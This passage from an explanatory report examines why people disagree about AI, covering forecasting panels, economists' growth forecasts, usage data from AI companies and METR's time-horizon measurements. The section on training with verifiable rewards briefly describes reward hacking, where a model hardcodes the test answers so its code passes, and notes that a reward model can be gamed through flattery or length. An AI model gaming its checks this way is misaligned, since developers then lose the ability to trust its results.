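| The same, forecast in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year in which AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On average, experts put AI's effect at about the level of electricity, and the public put it a quarter of the way from credit cards to electricity. Experts also thought much greater effects were quite possible, giving level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

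Over the nine months, the public's average rose by 0.07 of a level, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters. Agents improved greatly in that time, but many members of the public may not have used one or heard much about them. Others may have known about the improvement but thought it would make little difference to society by 2040. The averages alone can't separate these explanations.

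The experts and superforecasters didn't all change their forecasts in the same direction either. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level. After nine months of news, that last group expected considerably less of AI than before.

For the question about software tasks, respondents forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR's tests. The forecast concerns capability and the rate of progress and requires no judgement about society. The public's median date was seven years later than the experts', so the public seems to expect slower progress on this kind of work. But superforecasters expected this milestone two years earlier than the experts, which a gap between specialists and everyone else can't explain.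 Superforecasters may follow trends in the data more closely, while specialists may give more weight to obstacles they know about.

The panel's answers about whether AI will be good for the country also show how much a poll depends on who takes part. In LEAP, 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect over 20 years, more than twice the 17% in the survey by McClain and colleagues. Opinion is unlikely to have improved that much, since the public was still pessimistic in later polls. People who agree to answer a series of forecasting surveys may be more interested in AI than most, and the two surveys may also have offered different answer choices. If LEAP's public members are unusually keen on AI, the typical American may expect less of it than they do, and the gap with experts could be wider than the panel's figures suggest.

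Experts on the panel were cautious in their forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercial AI system that could outperform the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An expert with these views could expect AI to be as important as electricity and still think it a mistake to plan for human-level AI this decade.

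### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so all three groups expected the record to roughly double.

The longest time horizon METR had measured doubled before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, with a time horizon of three hours and six minutes at 80% success. That was already longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly as long as the other two median forecasts.

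The forecast dates for eight-hour tasks now look late as well. Going from just over three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If time horizons at 80% success double slightly less than twice a year, the trend Cotra started from for 50% success, they will reach eight hours early in 2027. That would be a year before the superforecasters' median date, three years before the experts' and ten before the public's. The calculation could be wrong if progress slows or if long tasks prove harder in some new way, but it assumes no acceleration.

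AI beat a forecast about mathematics by a wider margin. Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The seven problems each carry a million-dollar prize. Claude and Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

The early proof doesn't make 60% by 2040 a bad forecast, because an event that is likely within 15 years may happen in the second year. But if the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year. Most experts probably thought the later years more likely, so few can have expected the proof so soon.

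These examples all concern programming and mathematics, where AI has improved most, and they are among the first forecasts that anyone could check. They are weak evidence of whether experts are also too cautious about housework, hospitals or economic growth. But they do show that a forecast closer to the expert median can be less accurate. A programmer who expected more than the experts did in 2025 would have been more accurate about mathematics, even if his friends thought he expected too much.

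### A question about other people's answers

A forecast can be misread when its question is unclear, as happened with one of LEAP's first questions. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* reported as the chance of that scenario happening.

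The same belief about AI can produce different forecasts of a panel's vote, because a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average expectation is then a vote of 34% (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%). If she instead gives the result she thinks most likely, she will say 10%. If she misreads the question and gives her own probability of rapid progress, she will say 30%.

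Members of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out. The institute changed the wording in both its report and its post, and *Introducing LEAP* now has a note about the correction. According to the revised sentence, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say AI in 2030 most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show what each panellist meant. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question.

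The institute used the complicated wording so that it could score the forecasts. People may still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. A question about each panellist's own view would have been clearer, but the institute could not have scored the answers this way.

The correction didn't address another objection, that respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option. That scenario assumed that by the end of 2030 AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and that robots could load dishwashers in some homes. One of the researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that other people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already arrived. The two groups of critics therefore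 disagreed about what AI could already do.

Such scenario descriptions may also affect how much progress the public appears to expect. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which used the same kind of scenarios, the median member of the public gave rapid progress by 2030 a 19% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist. Yet the public members of LEAP expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks much later than experts did. People with no firm view may spread their probabilities fairly evenly across three scenarios, which would make them seem to expect faster progress than they do.

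### The pace of AI and its effects

Economists' forecasts again raise the question of what people disagree about when they disagree about the economy. In Karger and colleagues' moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In their rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent and can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI had to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

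On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but they forecast economic growth only a little above the usual projections. Their reasons included the slow adoption of earlier technologies, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure.

A forecast of this kind combines the chance of each scenario with the growth expected in it. With only two scenarios, the calculation is:

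Expected growth = (chance of rapid progress × growth if progress is rapid) + (chance of slow progress × growth if progress is slow)

Suppose the newsletter writer and the programmer both expect the economy to grow 2% a year if AI progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid. She gives rapid progress a 10% chance and he gives it 50%. Her forecast is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%, and his is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3.0%. They disagree only about how fast AI will progress, and news about the next generation of models could bring their forecasts together.

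Now suppose they both give rapid progress a 30% chance and still expect 2% growth if progress is slow. She thinks rapid progress would bring 3% growth, because lawyers and regulators would slow its effect on the economy, and he thinks it would bring 9%. Her forecast is 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 2% = 2.3%, and his is 0.3 × 9% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.1%. Their forecasts are further apart than before, although they agree on how likely rapid progress is. Better models would not settle this disagreement, and might widen the gap between the forecasts by making rapid progress more likely.

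Real economists differ in both ways at once, and each is also unsure of their own forecast. To separate these things, Karger and colleagues in effect imagined picking an economist at random, then a scenario according to that economist's odds, and finally a growth rate from the range that the economist thought possible in that scenario. Repeating this many times would produce a wide spread of growth rates. Statisticians measure such a spread by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and can split it into parts that add up to the whole. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the parts were:

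| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore contributed about 50 times as much as disagreement about its pace.

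Despite the 0.3% figure, economists disagreed substantially about the pace of progress. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. This disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because, on average, they didn't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. The median economist forecast 3.3% growth in 2030 if progress was rapid, compared with 2.5% for all scenarios together.

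In the two colleagues' first disagreement, their forecasts would become 2.1% and 2.5% if rapid progress brought only 3% growth instead of 4%. The gap between the forecasts would halve, from 0.8 to 0.4 percentage points, even though the colleagues would still disagree just as much about the chance of rapid progress. Because variance uses squared distances, the gap's contribution to the variance would fall to a quarter of what it was.

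Disagreement about how fast AI will progress can also matter more than disagreement about its effect on growth. Karger and colleagues gave an invented example of two forecasters who expected growth of 6% and 8% if progress was rapid, and about 2% otherwise. One gave rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gave it 40%. Disagreement about the scenario contributed 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario only 3.1%. So Cunningham's view that people disagree mainly about AI could be correct for people who think very capable AI would transform the economy, even though it doesn't describe these economists.

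Much of the economists' disagreement was about what AI will do to growth even if it doesn't surpass people at most work, though Karger and colleagues describe the main disagreement as one about the effects of "highly capable AI systems". About two-thirds of the 16.1% came from disagreement about growth under slow or moderate progress, and a third from the rapid scenario. The economists' growth forecasts varied more in the rapid scenario, but the economists thought that scenario unlikely, so it counted for less in the total.

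A second survey suggests that estimates of the pace of progress are less settled than the original survey's small percentage implies. In February 2026, LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the same questions. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the original figure, but forecast almost the same growth if it happened (3.0% rather than 3.3%). The second group may have included more enthusiasts, or economists may have raised their estimates as new models appeared after the original survey began in October.

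Experts disagreed even more about AI's effects when they forecast the labour market further ahead. The median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 62% today. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. Among the experts from AI companies and think tanks, disagreement about participation within the same scenario accounted for 61.7% of the variance in forecasts for 2050, while disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.7%.

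## Records of which AI systems people use and for what

Pollsters rarely ask which model a person uses, but the companies that run the models know from their own records. Some publish summaries, which readers can use to check Karpathy's claim that many people judge AI without having used the strongest models.

### Free, paid and agent users

Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reported in December that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every twelve weekly users. In July, Axios had reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, or about one in eighteen.

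These figures overstate the growth in the share of users who pay. The 50 million that OpenAI announced in February includes only individual subscribers, whereas the December total also includes business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports another nine million paying business users in February. Adding them raises the February share from 5.6% to about 6.6%, compared with 8.3% in December.

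Far fewer people run agents, although their number is growing quickly. OpenAI's two main agents are Codex, which began as a tool for programmers, and ChatGPT Work, which does more general office tasks. In early June, Codex had more than five million weekly users, most of them developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced ten million users for the two products together. This was still a tiny part of ChatGPT's user base, as 鲍 noted in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported that the two had more than 35 million weekly users by the end of September. That equals about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

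Even those 35 million people use agents in very different ways. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex records and found that just over a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. So programmers who leave an agent running overnight are probably unusual even among people who have agents.

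### Regular and occasional users

Weekly counts include people who open ChatGPT only once a week, and daily users are probably more likely to pay or to run agents. As a rough check, the Pew poll from February found that about a quarter of American adults, or around 65 million people, used chatbots daily. Even if every user of OpenAI's agents lived in the United States and used a chatbot daily, about 30 million American daily users would not use those agents. Some of them may run another company's agents, but many users of OpenAI's agents live outside the United States, so the claim that many daily users have never run an agent looks right.

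OpenAI at first offered Dots, an agent that runs continuously, only to some business customers and to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, according to Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). In December OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan, so many more people may soon try an agent without seeking one out.

OpenAI's counts can't show how many people use AI rarely or never. *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (Weinberg, 2026) collects American figures from other organisations, including Datos, which tracks web browsing, and the pollsters Gallup and the Searchlight Institute.

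| Source | Regular use | Occasional use | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datos, desktop computers, June 2025 | 21% (ten or more visits a month) | 17% | 62% |
| Searchlight, survey of Americans | 30% (at least a few times a month) | 29% (once a month or less) | 42% |
| Gallup, Generation Z, 2026 | 50% (more than once a month) | 31% (monthly or every few months) | 19% |

Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, concluded that roughly a third of Americans use AI actively, a third use it occasionally and a third never use it. These shares are very approximate. Datos left out phones, which may explain its high share of non-users, and Searchlight's figure for regular use is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure for daily use.

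Weinberg also cited Microsoft's estimate that just over 30% of working-age Americans spend at least 90 minutes a month on major AI services, an average of three minutes a day. That group could include both someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening and someone who supervises AI agents for a living.

### Which model answers

People who pay for ChatGPT don't always use its best model. Until August 2025, subscribers who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, had to choose one from a menu. GPT-5, released on 7 August, made that choice automatically. Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from less than 1% to 7%.

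Willison (2025) thought the old figures showed how few people had ever used the menu to get a better model. That is reasonable for Plus subscribers, though the share who had ever used a reasoning model may be higher than the 7% who used one on a given day. The figure for free users is weaker evidence about their choices because, according to Fortune (2025), GPT-5 gave them their first access to an OpenAI reasoning model.

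Automatic switching meant people didn't have to know which model to choose, but it also made it harder to tell which one they were using. The switch broke for part of GPT-5's first day, and in an update that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI admitted that the model had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Anyone who tried GPT-5 during that time could have honestly reported that it was disappointing. OpenAI promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

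Some people use AI without ever choosing a system. Axios noted that millions encounter AI through search summaries and customer-service bots, sometimes without realising it. Someone who reads search summaries every morning and occasionally notices an obvious mistake may accurately say that they use AI every day, but they would not appear in any of ChatGPT's figures.

Five months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reported a different measure, how much reasoning the model did for each person's questions. Among Plus subscribers, who all had the same access, those at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. They used almost three times as much per message, so they also sent more messages. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times the median subscriber's amount, not counting Codex. Among active users at companies with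 ChatGPT Enterprise, 14% had never used reasoning.

OpenAI presented this gap as a missed economic opportunity. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that the company was treating heavy use of reasoning as proof of productivity, and that OpenAI itself would gain most if people used more. This is a good objection, since a model can reason for a long time about something useless. But even if the figures don't measure productivity, they can still help explain the disagreement, because two people who pay the same $20 a month may see the model do very different amounts of work.

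The gap in AI use between companies has been widening too. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranked business customers by how much text its models generated for each active user. In January the top tenth generated 2.6 times as much as typical companies, and by June they generated 8.3 times as much. Agents probably explain a lot of this increase, because they produce far more text per task than a chat does. One agent, Codex, accounted for 64% of the text in June. The figures therefore exaggerate any difference in useful work, but they suggest that an employee's impression of AI depends heavily on where they work.

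Anthropic's records are the most direct evidence that people who chat with AI and people who program with it tend to get different models. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus, one of its most capable models, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in the chat assistant and Cowork, its agent for office work.

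However, how much people delegated depended more on the product they used than on the model. Anthropic used an AI classifier to rate, from 1 to 5, how much users left for Claude to decide in each conversation. Claude Code conversations scored an average of 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, and 0.26 points higher when only conversations with Sonnet, a mid-range model, were compared. About two-thirds of the 0.37-point difference arose because people left more to Claude on the same kinds of task in Claude Code, and the rest because they used it for different tasks.

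Blog posts are an example close to the newsletter writer's own work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction. If she borrowed the programmer's subscription but kept working paragraph by paragraph, she might notice slightly better writing and little else.

### What people ask for

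The largest published study of how people use ChatGPT is by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI. According to Empirical Economics of AI, they drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used AI classifiers to sort them by topic and purpose, so that nobody had to read private messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in the last year of that period.

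According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance, requests for information and writing made up nearly four-fifths of messages. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and advice, accounted for about 29%. Requests for information grew from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to 24%, although it still made up 40% of messages about work. Programming was a small share. Most requests were therefore for the kind of work where, in Karpathy's view, AI had improved least.

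According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the same three uses still led in August 2026, but people were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something rather than just answer.

Anthropic's June Economic Index shows that Claude's users do more technical work than ChatGPT's. Anthropic used a classifier to sort chat and Cowork conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%) were the most common results, and code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These shares can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's because Anthropic classified whole conversations by their main product, while OpenAI's study counted messages.

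Both sets of figures leave out a lot of programming. Anthropic's breakdown excludes Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, excludes Codex and business accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents technical work. OpenAI (2026) also suspected that people were moving such work from chat to Codex. If so, the records of chat assistants could show a falling share of technical work even while people used AI for more programming.

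### Practice with the same model

Practice might explain why two people get different results from the same model. For the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analyzed a million conversations from one week in February and found that experienced users succeed more often. "Experienced" meant having used Claude for at least six months, according to PPC Land.

Some of their advantage came from the tasks and models they chose. After Anthropic controlled for both, as well as for country and type of use, experienced users still had a success rate about four percentage points higher, according to The Decoder. Anthropic took this as evidence that people get better with practice, but people who got poor results early on may have stopped using Claude. Even if practice explained all four points, that would be small compared with the difference between the newsletter writer's and the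 programmer's views of AI.

Experienced users were also 8.7 percentage points less likely to give Claude a bare instruction and more likely to refine the work with it, so they had not simply learned to leave everything to Claude.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes every kind of task a person had ever tried and so can't go down.

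### What heavy users believe

Usage records show what people do with AI, which is a poor guide to what they think of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, stressed that all the figures came from OpenAI. Even if the figures are accurate, people have many reasons to use their employer's main product. A programmer at another company could run agents all day and still consider them no more important than a faster computer.

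OpenAI also decides which comparisons the public sees. For example, it announced that weekly business users of Codex had grown 108-fold in legal work since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Without the starting numbers, the public can't tell how many people now use Codex for legal work.

The June Economic Index came closer to connecting how people use AI with what they believe about it. Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their own work AI could do entirely by itself, today and in a year, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. People who more often handed Claude a whole task with little further input thought AI could do more of their work, as did people who used Claude Code for a larger share of their sessions.

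This is what Karpathy would predict, but Anthropic pointed out that people may learn what AI can do by delegating to it, or they may delegate because they already think it can do the work. Both could be true of the programmer, who learned something when his agent moved the billing code but probably wouldn't have gone to bed that night if he had expected it to fail. The question was also about each person's own job, so a programmer and a nurse could agree completely about AI and still give different answers, because AI can do more of a programmer's work.

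Respondents disagreed much less about the rate of progress than about what AI can do now. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year, and the expected increase was about the same in occupations where AI could already do a lot as in those where it could do little.

Experience in the job seemed to make people more doubtful about what AI could do. People who had worked for at least 15 years estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did, by about ten percentage points. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation. The experienced workers were especially likely to mention trust and managing people. They may know about parts of the job that beginners haven't seen yet, or overrate the parts they are proudest of.

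Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of the sample, compared with 4% of American employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five sessions, which excluded anyone who tried Claude twice and dismissed it. It compared types of use rather than free and paid plans, so the results don't show whether paying for a better plan changes anyone's opinion.

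The people who delegated most to AI were also the most optimistic about what it would do to their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. The young mathematicians, many of whom used AI for the central part of their research, were mostly gloomy. This may be because the two groups were giving up different kinds of work. Just over half of Anthropic's respondents hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, but proofs are the reason many mathematicians entered the field.

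## Tests of what the strongest systems can do

Karpathy thought AI had improved greatly at programming and mathematics but much less at writing and advice. Researchers can test this by giving successive models the same work and grading the results, whereas usage records show only what people ask AI to do, not how well it does it. The tests support him about programming and mathematics. The strongest models are clearly worse at work that depends on judgement than at these, but it is less clear that they are improving slowly at it.

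### Training with verifiable rewards

AI has improved quickly at programming partly because a computer can check a program. Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. One exercise might be to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. The company prepares tests with known answers: 2000 and 2024 are leap years, while 1900 and 2023 are not. Training then repeats a cycle:

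1. The model writes several versions of the function, say eight.
2. A computer runs the tests on each version. Two versions pass and earn a reward of 1. The other six treat 1900 as a leap year and earn 0.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average, which is 0.25. The versions that passed are 0.75 above it, and those that failed are 0.25 below.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that text like the passing versions becomes more likely and text like the failing versions becomes less likely.
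5. The model moves on to another exercise.

This method is a form of reinforcement learning, and the test result is a verifiable reward. Nobody has to read the eight functions, so a company can run the cycle millions of times. The exercises must be the right difficulty, because if all eight versions pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The tests also have to be good. A function that just listed the right answers for those four years would pass, and training would encourage more functions like it, a problem known as reward hacking.

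No such test exists for the opening paragraph of a newsletter. A company can pay people to pick the better of two drafts, but this is slow and people often disagree. It can also train a second model to predict which draft people would pick, and use the predictions as rewards. The first model may then learn to produce whatever the second one scores too highly, such as flattery or length. Advice is even harder to test. If someone asks whether to leave a job, the outcome may take years to appear, and nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out.

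Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It called programming and mathematics natural targets for reinforcement learning, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

AI companies also have a commercial reason to concentrate on programming. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model costs $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a newsletter paragraph costs about a cent, while an agent that produces two million tokens overnight costs at least $80. A software company may gladly pay that for work that would have taken a programmer a week, so one such night can bring in as much revenue as thousands of newsletter paragraphs.

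Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose the subjects of their benchmark on similar grounds. They included software engineering, chip design and finance but left out government and real estate, because they thought progress in frontier models mattered most where the models would have the most impact. They noted that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. This gives AI companies a reason to favour the programmer over the newsletter writer, though it doesn't prove that revenue determines what they train their models to do. AI companies also employ many programmers, so a better programming agent helps them build the next model.

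### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on this kind of work is METR's time horizon. METR explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Until this autumn, it used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Where possible, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task from the same instructions the AI gets, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a success or failure.

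Models usually succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results. The formula that METR uses is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of b. Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

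horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a steepness (b) of 0.8. For an 80% success rate (p = 0.8), 1/p − 1 is 0.25 and 1/b is 1.25, so the horizon is 16 × 0.25^1.25, or about 2.8 hours. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve would be far more reliable on shorter tasks.

| Success rate | Horizon if b = 0.8 | Horizon if b = 1.6 |
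|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 2.8 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 54 minutes |

The first column is fairly realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The bottom row comes only from the formula. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% success, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

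A model can also complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. By the same formula, the model in the first column would succeed at one in five tasks that take a person 90 hours. A programmer who tried five such tasks could truthfully report an astonishing success, while a colleague who needed all five done could truthfully call the agent unreliable.

### A famous graph that is easy to misread

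METR's graph plots each model's 50% time horizon against its release date. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called it the most famous chart in AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of components on a chip. They also say the graph has encouraged calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

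Few other technical measurements of AI have reached so many people, probably in part because this one uses units of time. Most people understand the difference between a five-minute job and a day's work, while a score of 166 on an index means nothing to them. But the familiar unit also makes the graph easy to misread.

A time horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR. Small tasks also don't add up to a longer horizon. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem.

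A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from one such task to another. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it had always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two programmers who each kept giving it a different task of this length could therefore form opposite opinions of it.

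The length of task AI could complete was doubling roughly every seven months, but Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI itself was "getting twice as good" in that time. In the example with a steepness of 0.8, a model whose horizon doubles goes from 50% to 64% success on tasks at the old horizon, and from 86% to 92% on tasks a tenth as long. A person who gives AI the same short jobs every week may hardly notice the improvement.

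METR gives several reasons not to read an AI's eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of anybody's job. The people it times are new to the task, so they resemble freelancers or new employees more than people who know the project well. Its tasks come with clear instructions, and software can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

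METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely, and it expects those for all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and warns that a horizon summarises results on one set of tasks and is not a constant property of a model.

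### How robust the trend is

Two people can read the graph correctly and still give different rates of progress, depending on the period they measure. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used an enlarged set of tasks and reported doubling times for several periods, which correspond to very different amounts of growth in a year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
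| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The last row is based on few models, but the acceleration is hard to dismiss because the doubling time also shortened on METR's older tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, expected the faster pace to last only until reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing power that companies spend on training.

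The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. When METR compared such estimates with the times people actually took, it concluded that four-fifths were within a factor of four. METR's choice of tasks can also change the result considerably. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls to just over seven hours without the tasks it had made public.

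Failures on very easy tasks can distort the curve too. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Anyone who compares two models by their 50% horizons alone could therefore be misled about which is more useful.

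In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons rose by 28–47% when the calculation accounted for people's failed attempts. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

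The doubling time is steadier than the horizons themselves because it depends on the ratio between them. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks could change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced such an error by tending to give harder tasks to more skilled people.

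In October, Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. METR's curve treats a rise from three minutes to 30 as the same amount of progress as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian instead used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, without assuming in advance how difficulty rose with human time. They found that difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere, so the first tenfold rise was much easier than the second. Their model was also better than METR's at predicting results they had set aside for testing.

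Some of the progress on the graph was therefore easier than it looks. Models crossed the easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. But that stretch can't explain the growth since then. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result concerns what a doubling means, so it isn't evidence that progress has stalled.

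### The November update and work that needs judgement

By spring 2026 the strongest models were too good for METR's tasks, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. Reports of it give a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

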